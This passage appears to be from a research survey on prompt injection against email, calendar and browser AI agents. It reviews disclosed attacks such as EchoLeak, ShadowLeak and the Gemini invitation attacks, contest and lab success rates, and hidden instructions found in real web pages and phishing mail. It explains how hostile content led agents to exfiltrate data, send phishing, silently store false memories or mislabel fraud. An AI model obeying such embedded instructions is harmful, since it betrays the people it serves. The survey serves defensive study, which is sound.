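Aim Labs first built a version of EchoLeak that needed the employee to click a link in the answer. Replacing the link with an image removed the click, because software has long loaded images automatically when it displays a page. The term "zero-click" therefore best describes how the data got out. The Outlook reminder flaw of 2023 also made a program contact a server that an attacker had chosen.

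Blocking images in incoming mail would not have stopped this attack, because the image was in Copilot's own answer. Microsoft restricted the sites from which the Copilot page could load images, but the people who found the attack bypassed the restriction through one of Microsoft's own services. If the page had loaded the image only when the employee chose to, the attack would have needed a click again. This would probably have inconvenienced users very little, since few answers about company business need a picture from an outside server.

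However, it would have closed only one route for data to leave. In a short comment on the disclosure, Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of a data-stealing attack already seen in a dozen products, and again blames the "lethal trifecta". An agent that can browse the web has the third element of that trifecta, outside communication, even if it loads no images.

### Requests to go through mail or a calendar

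In the remaining cases, the owner asked the assistant to check the inbox, calendar or documents that contained the stranger's message. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes 14 attack scenarios against Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. Most began with a meeting invitation, and others used an email or a shared document. When the owner asked about coming events or recent mail, Gemini read the stranger's text and followed the instructions in it. In several scenarios, the harm came only after the owner sent the assistant another message.

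The results were unusually varied because Gemini could control other apps and home devices. In the researchers' tests it read abuse aloud, deleted a calendar event, turned on a boiler and opened the windows of a flat. On Android phones it also opened other apps, which let the researchers find a phone's approximate location, start a video call that showed the user, and collect meeting titles and an email's subject line. The researchers took one of their 14 scenarios, planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, from someone else's earlier demonstration.

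A Google Calendar setting determines whether a stranger's invitation can get into a calendar before its owner has responded. The calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the owner responds to the emailed invitation. The third option delays the invitation's entry, so an assistant asked about next week's meetings would not read an ignored one. The assistant could still read the accompanying email when asked about recent mail. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people never change the default.

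The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Before they published, Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter treatment of web addresses and better detection of prompt injections. It tested the changes by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. The researchers estimate, using their own scale, that a suitable set of safeguards would reduce the risks to medium or lower, but they report no new attack on the repaired product. In its reply, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although they had worked on the live service against the researchers' own accounts, which were the only targets.

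Exploiting ShadowLeak, a vulnerability in the Deep Research mode of OpenAI's ChatGPT, required a more explicit request from the user. Deep Research spends a while collecting material and then writes a report. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, users can ask it to search the web or their own inbox. Researchers at the security company Radware found that a single hostile email could make it send private details from a Gmail account to an outside server.

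Radware's *ShadowLeak* states that this happened with no user action. BeyondMachines' *Service-Side prompt injection exfiltration vulnerability reported in ChatGPT's Deep Research Agent* repeats the claim in its opening paragraph, but its list of the attack's steps includes the victim asking the agent to analyse their emails. The list is the better description. Nothing the user did looked dangerous, but the agent was reading the mailbox because the user had asked it to.

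Deep Research ran on OpenAI's computers and sent the data from there, so no image had to load on the user's side and the user's employer could not see the traffic on its own network. The user's PC was almost completely isolated from the hostile email, but the inbox was still exposed because the agent could read it and connect to the web. Radware demonstrated the attack only on Gmail, but BeyondMachines lists ten other services that users could connect to Deep Research and considers them exposed in the same way.

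ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) reports that OpenAI learned of the flaw on 18 June 2025 and patched it in early August, more than a month before publication. According to Adversa AI, researchers later got past the new safeguards with an attack called ZombieAgent, which OpenAI fixed in December.

#### Browsers that act for their users

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude model operate the Chrome browser, and ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. Both can act on websites where the owner is already logged in. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes attacks on both that the security company Zenity disclosed in August 2026.

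In the Claude case, the owner asked for a summary of the latest emails, one of which was hostile. The attack could copy the contents of the Gmail inbox to an outside server, share every file in the owner's Google Drive with the attacker and take over accounts on Slack and X. The extension has a mode in which Claude asks the owner before acting, but Adversa AI reports that one of the attacks worked in that mode too.

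The Atlas case started on X, the social network. The owner asked the agent to do something routine with a post, such as signing them up for a newsletter, but the page also included a stranger's comment under the post, which redirected the agent. In one demonstration, the agent sent phishing messages to all of the owner's WhatsApp contacts. In another, it changed the delivery address on Amazon and arranged a purchase for the attacker.

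Zenity reported the Claude findings in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label that bug-reporting schemes generally use for reports that need no immediate fix. OpenAI acknowledged the Atlas report in January. The flaws in both products were still unpatched when SecurityWeek wrote about them in August. According to SecurityWeek, Atlas has no easy patch because the attack uses the browser's core functions, reading pages and acting across websites. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity hijacked five AI browsers this way, starting with Perplexity's Comet in March.

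### How much of this happened before anyone asked

The researchers and companies mean different things by zero-click. Cohen and colleagues mean that nobody has to click a link or an attachment. Adversa AI includes any attack in which the victim does nothing "outside their normal workflow", so an attack can be zero-click even if the victim has to ask an assistant for a summary. By that standard, opening an infected Word document from a customer might also be zero-click for someone whose job is to read such documents.

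Nassi and colleagues are more careful, and call their Gemini attacks "1/2-click". The owner has to ask about mail or meetings, but since most people check these several times a day, they argue that the attacks are close to zero-click. That is probably right for an attacker who can wait a few hours. But the argument overlooks that an owner who hears about the danger can stop asking the assistant about mail, which wouldn't help if the assistant read each message on arrival.

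If the assistant had waited for its owner to choose a particular message, the picture worm would have stayed in the inbox doing nothing. So would the EchoLeak email, unless the employee had picked it out for Copilot. These two cases, along with the stored versions of the worm, are therefore evidence about automatic ingestion. In EchoLeak, the system handled the email twice before anyone chose it. It first added the email to its searchable store, which Cohen and colleagues note Copilot does automatically with incoming messages. The model read the email only at the second stage.

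Waiting to be asked would have made little difference to ShadowLeak or the attack on Claude in Chrome, because the owner had already asked the agent to go through the mail. The owner could have chosen the messages one by one, but the request was meant to avoid that work. The Atlas attack is similar, since an agent can hardly use a page without reading it. These cases are evidence of the danger of letting a powerful agent read untrusted content at all. The same is mostly true of the Gemini study, although a stricter calendar setting could have kept some invitations from Gemini.

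The models in the products in the table read nothing until they received a request, so researchers could not demonstrate an attack that began when the content arrived. The lack of such a demonstration doesn't suggest that reading on arrival is safe. In each product, the model followed the stranger's instructions once it had read them. These attacks don't require a person to make the request at that moment, and an agent with a standing instruction to summarise new mail would make it automatically.

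In 2025, Nassi and colleagues warned of future "0-click" attacks on software that runs a model whenever data comes in, such as Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications of incoming messages. They did not test such an attack, and the warning implies that they did not consider their own attacks fully zero-click.

Two later cases on Adversa AI's list come closer to an attack that starts when the content arrives, before a user asks for anything. In one, ShareLeak, an attacker filled in a public form connected to an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and the agent emailed them customer data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026. Adversa AI doesn't say whether submitting the form was enough to start the agent or whether an employee had to use it, so the case doesn't establish that the attack worked without a user's request.

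The other, TrustFall, did not need a request for each item. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can check proposed changes to a software project automatically. In this mode, nobody sees the usual question about whether to trust the project's files, and a stranger's proposed change could start a program with access to the project's secret keys. The software started a program named in the project's settings, so no model had to misread anything. This makes TrustFall more like an Office macro that runs without a click than a prompt injection. Anthropic declined the report, arguing that a user who answers yes to the trust question consents to the project's settings. That argument is hard to apply when nobody is there to answer. Adversa AI lists the flaw as partly fixed.

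### Favourable tests and interested finders

Like the older case reports, these disclosures show that attacks are possible but not how often they happen. Apart from the worm study, they include little information about how many attempts failed, or how the same email would do against a different model or a fuller mailbox. Controlled experiments on email agents are a better source for success rates. The researchers also acted as both attacker and victim. In the Gemini study, they wrote the invitation, owned the account that received it, and typed the question that triggered the attack. That is the responsible way to test a live product, but it removes most of what could go wrong for a real attacker, such as a victim who never asks the assistant about meetings.

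*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) collects 36 prominent studies and incidents involving prompt injection. They show that the problem isn't limited to one vendor, but such a collection leaves out most of the attacks that failed.

Several of those who found the attacks also sell protection against them. Ravia's account of EchoLeak recommends guardrails that Aim Labs had developed, and Adversa AI's list directs readers to its own security platform. This commercial interest is a reason to distrust their superlatives, such as Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first practical attack on an application built on a language model. Willison saw it as a variation on a familiar pattern. The commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all changed their products in response.

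Often only vendors can tell whether criminals used a flaw, and vendors have their own interests. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is the best evidence available, but outsiders can't check it. An affected employee would have had trouble checking too, because the researchers who found the flaw could make Copilot leave the hostile email out of its answer. Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

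Vendors fixed the flaws behind the Copilot, Gemini and Deep Research attacks before the public heard of them, so an attacker who read about the attacks could not simply repeat them. Those disclosures describe products from early or mid-2025, and the vendors have since replaced the models. The Zenity findings are more recent and more worrying, because the attacks still worked after two vendors had had at least seven months to respond.

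## Controlled experiments on email agents

Experiments can show how often a hostile email takes over an agent. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Published rates for email agents range from below 1% to above 90%. Much of the spread depends on how good the hostile emails were and how many tries the attackers had, so a rate means little without the details of the test.

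### A contest with 461,640 submissions

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest held between December 2024 and April 2025. In two rounds, 839 people competed for prizes by sending emails to a simulated mail assistant. To succeed, a contestant had to make the assistant send an email that its user had not asked for, with the right address and content. Contestants made 461,640 submissions, which included 208,095 different emails. By comparison, AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 629 attack cases.

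| Level | What the simulated user asked for | When the model saw the hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | Always |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | Always |
| 3 | Information about a named project | Only if a search ranked it among the ten most relevant |
| 4 | Information about a budget | As in level 3, and the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email |

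The organisers used four kinds of defence, separately and together: a prompt that marked the emails as data, a text classifier from Microsoft, a second language model acting as a judge, and a detector that monitored the first model's internal activity for signs that it had changed task. Contestants knew which defence they faced. The contest website showed them which step had failed, and they could try again without penalty.

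Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded from start to finish. This rate is a poor guide to the danger from a serious attacker, because some submissions only tested how a defence reacted, and teams often worked on one problem until they solved it. About 29,000 different emails made the assistant use its sending tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences. Emails that escaped detection were less likely to trigger the tool, apparently because disguising an attack made it less effective.

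Text classifiers caught only 60–68% of the attacks. Ordinary work emails are full of instructions, and some successful attacks looked just like them. The judge caught 99.4%, and contestants needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it as to beat a classifier. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest the judge did better because it had the context and could check whether an email was meant to make a mail assistant send something.

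In the second round, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two original models, when all the defences ran together. But the combined defences wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 genuine emails from Enron. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would have to recover about five of them.

#### What changed when a search had to find the email

Surprisingly, success was not clearly harder in levels 3 and 4 than in levels 1 and 2, and results followed much the same pattern at each level. This is weak evidence about real mailboxes, because the contestants knew the subject of the user's question in advance, the mailbox held only invented emails, and the website told contestants whether the search had found their email. A stranger writing to an office worker would usually have none of these advantages. The second round left out the search levels, so the contest never tested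 the strongest defences in them.

Attackers fooled GPT-4o-mini more often when it was reading more emails at once. An assistant that summarises a whole night's mail in one go may therefore be easier to attack than one that reads a couple of messages, but this result comes from one small model.

The researchers later replayed contest attacks on other models, and these succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 32% against a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. They also had a language model write 500 new attack emails based on the successful ones. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. The researchers didn't revise the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker could probably succeed more often against GPT-5.2.

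The contest's main goal was to make the assistant send an unauthorised email, so its rates may not apply to other kinds of harm. It also didn't test assistants that read email on arrival, since in every level a user had asked the assistant for something.

### An attack designed for mail

Many tests of agents use a few standard attack templates, which are easy to repeat but may not be what a capable attacker would send. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared such templates with an attack designed for email agents. The researchers built agents from four programming frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacks had four goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing emails, giving the owner a false answer, and tampering with the mailbox. The researchers ran each attack 20 times for every combination of model and goal, or 480 times in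 total.

| Type of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Four generic templates | 4.58–8.13% |
| Five more elaborate general attacks | 5.00–33.13% |
| The mail-specific attack | 73.54% (353 of 480) |

The mail-specific attack misleads the agent about the state of the mailbox so that the harmful action seems necessary for the owner's task. Its success rate ranged from 57.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% against DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer who tested these agents only with the templates would have found success rates between a sixteenth and a ninth as high. Ordinary mail filters might not help much, since four popular spam and phishing classifiers each flagged fewer than 10% of the hostile emails.

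In 12 of the 127 failed trials, the agent stopped to ask the user for confirmation or further authorisation. The researchers note that requiring approval for every risky action would reduce the harm but also disrupt the automation that people use these agents for.

#### All 63 applications

Wu and colleagues then tested 63 email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. They used their own test accounts, and every attack aimed to steal a private email they had planted. They hijacked every application, in all 870 combinations of application, model and mail service they tried.

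That 100% is not comparable with the 73.54%, because here the researchers kept sending emails until one worked. In the part of the test that varied the model, they needed 696 attempts for 378 hijacks, a success rate of about 54% per attempt. Attacks with the same goal succeeded about 77% of the time in the controlled trials, so the finished applications were somewhat harder to attack. This difference would matter little to the owner, since the attacker needed fewer than two emails on average.

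The sample is also weak evidence about the assistants that Microsoft and Google build into their mail services, which have different safeguards and much larger security teams. The researchers contacted 67 vendors, including those of the four frameworks, and 22 acknowledged the risk. Their reports led to 16 CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for known flaws, but those flaws were still unfixed at publication.

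#### Checking the claim

Most general defences barely affected the mail-specific attack. Four methods that warned the model or marked the email as outside text left the attack's success rate at 71–73%, and two detectors based on language models left it at 70–71%. Defences that limited or checked the agent's actions worked better. Progent, which restricts an agent to the tools its task requires, cut the rate to 26.67%, and AlignmentCheck, which checks whether the agent has departed from the user's goal, cut it to 37.5%.

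Wu and colleagues stopped the attack in all 480 trials with a prototype that checks an email's claims about the mailbox against the mail server before the agent acts on them. The prototype then checks whether the proposed action, its recipient and its scope fit the owner's request. Neither check depends on the model recognising a hostile email.

This worked because a mail server can verify claims about its own mailbox, much as Outlook could check the location of a reminder sound. But if a removal firm wrote that the owner had agreed by phone to pay a deposit, no server could confirm it, leaving only the second check. The prototype is good evidence for verifying claims wherever a reliable record exists, but its perfect score applies only to an attack that depended on a checkable claim.

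### Whether a search will select the hostile email

If an assistant reads only what it needs to answer a question, its owner's safety depends partly on the search that selects that content. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker can influence what the search selects.

Many assistants search with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search retrieves the stored items whose lists are closest to the question's. In this study, it retrieved five items per question. The researchers tested 100 questions on each of 11 public collections, which ranged from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and added one hostile item per question.

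An ordinary hostile text never reached the top five search results. This favours reading on request, because an attacker who writes only instructions for the model may never get them read. But when the researchers tuned the text to a particular question, the search returned it nearly every time on most of the collections, and usually more than 80% of the time on the two hardest. Tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

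The size of the collection made no clear difference. The attack was harder when many genuine documents closely matched the question, because they competed for the same five places. So an owner is probably better protected when asking about something discussed in dozens of emails than when asking about a subject hardly anyone has mentioned.

Chang and colleagues also tested agents on the mail of an Enron employee, with ten questions that such a person might ask. The agents often reworded the question before searching, but the tuned email still reached the top five in at least 98% of cases. What happened next depended heavily on the goal and the system:

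| What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent emails a phishing link to all contacts | 92–98% | 58–84% |
| One agent runs a harmful program | 2–4% | 22–26% |
| A team of agents runs a harmful program | 72–80% | 36–42% |

The ranges cover two versions of the attack. GPT-4o almost always refused to run the program when working alone, but not when working in a team. The researchers suggest that the agent running the program trusted another agent and never saw the hostile email. An assistant may therefore find a hostile email nearly every time but rarely obey it, or may obey it much more often after another part of the system changes.

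These results apply directly to agents that read email only on request. When the owner asks a question about, say, the office move, the search determines which emails the agent reads, and an attacker can write an email to match likely questions. Matching a question doesn't help the attacker if the owner instead selects an email after seeing its sender and subject, but the study didn't test that kind of request. The study therefore weakens the case for waiting until the owner asks a question much more than the case for waiting until the owner chooses a message.

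The attacker also had advantages here, because the researchers knew the questions and, in the main tests, the embedding model. When they tuned items for one small model and tried them on OpenAI's, the search returned only 10% of them, but items tuned for OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the models tested. They did not test systems that combine embeddings with other kinds of search or rerank the results, and they concede that such systems might resist the attack better. Rewording the user's question reduced the attack's success only slightly, and the researchers could make up the loss by adapting their items.

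### How the exposure adds up

A simple calculation shows how much an owner might gain if the assistant read less. Suppose that strangers send *n* hostile emails over some period. The assistant reads each one with probability *r*, and follows an email that it has read with probability *p*. Each email then succeeds with probability *rp* and fails with probability 1 − *rp*. If the emails are independent of one another, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *rp*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

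1 − (1 − *rp*)^*n*

If an assistant reads 20 hostile emails that each have a 5% chance of success, close to the rate of the weakest template in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If it reads emails only when a request requires them, and each hostile email has a 10% chance of being read, the chance falls to about 10%. If each has an 80% chance of being read, it is about 56%. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with the success rate of the mail-specific attack.

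| Chance that the agent follows an email it has read | Reads all 20 | Reads each with probability 80% | Reads each with probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 56% | 10% |
| 73.54% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 78% |

Reading only a tenth of the emails cuts the risk to about a seventh of its original level against the weak attack, but only to about four-fifths against the strong one. Selective reading therefore helps most when the model already resists most attacks.

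Chang and colleagues show that *r* may be close to zero for an untuned email and close to one for a tuned email if the owner asks the expected question. It also rises as the owner asks more questions. If each question has a 1% chance of retrieving a particular email, the chance that the assistant has read it after 100 separate questions is about 63%. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, similarly points out that even moderate success rates (*p*) add up to a substantial risk as agents act on their own more often.

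The assumption of independence is unrealistic. Twenty emails from one attacker would probably resemble each other, so a model that ignores the first is likely to ignore the rest. In the extreme case, an email always works on 5% of agents and never on the others. Sending 20 copies to one randomly chosen agent then gives a 5% chance of success instead of 64%. But an attacker who learns from failures, as the contestants did, can make later emails more effective.

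The search also links the emails to one another, because hostile emails on the same subject may all match the same question but compete for a few places in the prompt. The formula treats *p* as fixed, though it may depend on how far into a task the agent is when it reads the email. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes experiments designed to test this possibility. The percentages in the table illustrate how the quantities combine and are not forecasts for any real mailbox.

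### The same agent with and without a request

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They tested personal agents with long-term memory, such as the open-source OpenClaw. The agent checked the inbox either because a scheduler started a routine check or because a user asked it to. They ran each model on the same 56 test cases in both conditions.

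The attacker wanted the agent to store a false memory without telling the user, and to act on it in a later conversation. The table shows the first step separately from the whole attack.

| Model | False memory stored, scheduled | False memory stored, requested | Whole attack, scheduled | Whole attack, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 94.6% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 51.8% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
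| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 98.2% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 96.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

For all six models, the whole attack succeeded more often in scheduled checks than when the agent was answering a request. Most models, though, stored the false memory about equally often in both conditions. The gap arose mainly because agents answering a request more often revealed the attack to the user in their replies. MiniMax-M2.5 did so in most cases because it tended to write out its reasoning in the reply.

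Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the main exception. It stored the false memory in 41 of 56 scheduled checks and 29 of 56 requested ones, so the request itself may have made it less likely to do so. With six models and only 56 cases each, some of that gap could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a more watchful user, who asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the whole attack then succeeded only 1.8% of the time, down from 75%. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have had to read the report and correct the memory. Agents running scheduled checks often stay silent unless they find something that seems to need attention, so there may be no report to read. A language model judged whether each reply gave the attack away, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would have noticed it.

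In both conditions the agent went through the inbox, and the user who made the request did not choose particular emails. The experiment therefore compares a standing instruction with a direct request to check everything, and *r* is about the same in both. The experiment shows that having somebody present to see the result helps, but it can't show how much safer an agent would be if it read fewer emails.

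Other studies test either requested or background reading, but not both. In the email test of *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the user asks the agent to check the five latest emails and reply. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who also ran the memory experiment, argue in an earlier paper, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), that background reading is more dangerous because users don't see where the agent's information came from. They measured what happens after background reading but had no matching group of requested reads.

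Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing an agent that reads every email on arrival with the same agent, given the same mailbox, waiting for its owner to choose an email. Such an experiment would need real people going through realistic mail for several weeks, because the result depends on which hostile emails they would choose for the agent to read and how often they would ask for a summary of everything.

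## Measurements of hostile instructions found in real mail and web pages

Nobody knows how many hostile emails and web pages an ordinary assistant encounters, so laboratory success rates cannot be turned into a forecast. In 2026 several groups searched the public web and their customers' mail for instructions written for AI models, and they found thousands. Most were crude, and many were not criminal. The most common targets were web crawlers and mail filters, which read whatever they encounter without anyone asking for that item.

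### Google's scan of archived pages

In April 2026 Google published results from a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The team first searched for phrases that often occur in prompt injections. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each passage by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on its page, and people checked the final results.

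The first step mostly found false positives, because research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection quote examples of it.

Some of the real instructions Google found were pranks that changed an assistant's tone of voice. Others came from site owners who wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context, wanted assistants to recommend their business, or wanted to keep AI agents away. One owner sent agents to a page that never finished loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the data-stealing attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

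Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. At that pace it would triple in a year, but the figure is hard to interpret because Google doesn't give the number of cases, which could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots also differ in size by as much as half, and Google doesn't say whether it allowed for that. Google expects the scale and sophistication of attacks to grow soon because agents can now do more for an attacker and attackers have begun using agents to automate their own work. This argument about incentives is sensible, but the 32% increase adds only a little support for it.

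### Who writes instructions into web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the counts that Google left out. They searched for 3,963 phrases across 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as instructions to an AI system, so more than half were false alarms. The confirmed instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

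They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Because those searches targeted likely cases, they can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are, but they show more fully what people are trying to achieve with them.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
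| Stop AI from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total of 15,387 because an instruction can have several purposes. Data theft is a purpose of fewer than one in a thousand instructions, although it is the aim of many published demonstrations.

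Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a lot of it seems to be self-defence, judging by the host counts. The whole collection covers only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must have carried both disruptive and protective instructions. A site owner who tries to fill a scraper's database with rubbish is hostile to the scraper, but is very different from a criminal trying to get into somebody's mailbox.

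Site operators had placed about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl part. Only 220, under 2%, were in comments and other contributions from visitors, the nearest thing on the web to an email from a stranger.

Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the instructions. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company that had also looked for such instructions, took shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, but that neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Site owners who copy an anti-scraping line from each other would produce the same pattern, so shared templates alone are weak evidence of organised crime.

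#### How often models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They had 13 models summarise web pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed most often, up to 8% of the time. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These rates are far below those of the best laboratory attacks, which is unsurprising because most site owners paste in a line meant for any crawler. The low rates are reassuring about the instructions now on the web, but they don't measure how the same models would do against a competent attacker.

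### Mail written for the filter

Outsiders can't search private mailboxes as they can search the web, so the figures for mail come from companies that filter it. Most of these companies, including Sublime Security and Barracuda, which have published the most on this, also sell protection against the attacks they report.

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime reported that the most frequent type of attack the company was seeing tried to get an AI filter to classify a malicious message as harmless. The type that makes headlines, in which a model ignores its instructions, made up less than 1%. Attacks on agents that manage a mailbox were mostly proofs of concept, and Bertiger and Wescott didn't expect many until such agents were the norm. A month later, their colleagues Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts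 to get a harmless verdict from AI security tools made up "almost all" of the prompt injection Sublime had been seeing.

That finding depends on a broad definition of prompt injection. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" for attacks that try to make an agent act and "indirect" for those that try to confuse a filter, whereas researchers usually call both indirect because both arrive in content. Neither of the two examples that Bertiger and Wescott give contains an instruction. The senders had padded their messages with harmless text, in one case from a romance novel, to make them look innocent. Spammers used the same technique against statistical filters long before language models.

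*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails with this sort of padding. On a strict definition these emails are not prompt injection, but they show how much effort criminals put into getting past AI filters.

Other emails do contain instructions aimed at the filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a message of 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com and included an instruction for any language model reading it to classify it as benign. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (July 2025) had already warned that attackers were tampering with companies' AI security features. The email that Scholten and Filar analysed contained a passage imitating technical data. They believe it was there to distract a scanner from the phishing link, but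 this is their inference, because the passage includes no request for a particular classification.

#### The old scanner problem again

AI mail filters are the closest current example of the old antivirus problem, because they too read every message on arrival. This helps explain why attackers write instructions for them. A criminal who emails a thousand companies doesn't know which recipients have an AI assistant, what it can do or when it will read the message, but can be fairly sure that some filter will read the message immediately. Hostile instructions in web pages are similarly aimed mainly at crawlers and scrapers. This pattern may only reflect that crawlers and filters are still the most common AI readers, in which case the targets will change as assistants spread.

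The harm is much smaller than it was with the antivirus engines, where a flaw could give a stranger control of the whole machine. If a filter misjudges a phishing email and delivers it, the recipient still has to fall for it. The harm stays that small only while the filter just sorts mail. Sublime advertises an AI analyst that automatically handles emails users have reported, and a second agent that uses the analyst's results to close gaps in detection. A wrong verdict in such a system could also affect later messages.

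Sublime had seen a few dozen unique cases in the week Wescott spoke to IT Brew, a trade publication, but Wescott said of attempts to get past the filters, "We did not see it work". Sublime might never have counted an email that fooled its filter, though, because the email would have gone into the customer's inbox as harmless.

Counting only the attacks a filter recognises also distorts the proportions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter recognises 90% of clumsy attacks and 10% of well-written ones. If its maker reports 99 clumsy attacks and one well-written one, about 110 and 10 actually arrived, so well-written attacks made up 8% of the total, not the reported 1%. Clumsy attacks would still be the large majority, but the filter would have missed nine of the ten well-written ones, which mattered most.

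#### A million hits and no instructions

Microsoft (2026) built a detector for a trace that hidden AI instructions can leave in an email. A few ordinary emoji triggered the first version. After Microsoft corrected it, most of the remaining hits came from mail-security products, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages.

On 9 February 2026, the detector's hits jumped from about 21,000 messages a day to more than 1.3 million, and they stayed high on weekdays for roughly three months. The researchers read a sample of the messages and found no instructions to an AI. About 96% of the hits came from a phishing campaign offering business loans, which used the trick to hide financial words from spam filters. Anyone who saw only the hit counts would have mistaken this for a surge in prompt injection. Other layers of Microsoft's protection, such as sender-reputation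 checks, flagged over 99% of the messages.

Before the campaign began, the detector was finding mostly harmless leftovers. This is the best reason to distrust any count of suspicious emails when nobody has read the emails. It is also evidence against the idea that hidden instructions of this kind were already common in mail early in the year.

### Mail written for the assistant

On 22 October 2026, Sublime observed an invoice fraud campaign that included instructions for AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails to companies' financial controllers with invoices of around $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity firm. To persuade the human reader, the senders posed as the recipient's own chief executive or co-founder, invented an earlier exchange of messages and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also hid an instruction for any agent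 reading the email to forward the invoice to the company's accounts-payable address.

This request is modest compared with the demonstrations against Copilot or Gemini. Nothing secret leaves the company, the agent only does what a controller's assistant does with invoices every day, and somebody in accounts still has to pay. But it is hard to defend against for the same reason. A rule that stops an agent from communicating outside the company would not have blocked it, because the address was internal.

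Sublime tried the email on several models. Some outputs omitted the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any model forwarding the invoice, or say how many companies received it or whether any paid. The campaign is good evidence that criminals have begun writing instructions for mail agents, but it doesn't yet show that they earn anything from it. It came four months after Sublime's "almost all" statement, but one campaign is too little to show that the proportions have changed.

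*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a similar case that Barracuda published on 7 October. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on the sender's reputation. It offered the reader a password-protected attachment. If the reader ignored the attachment, hidden text in the email could still make an assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox.

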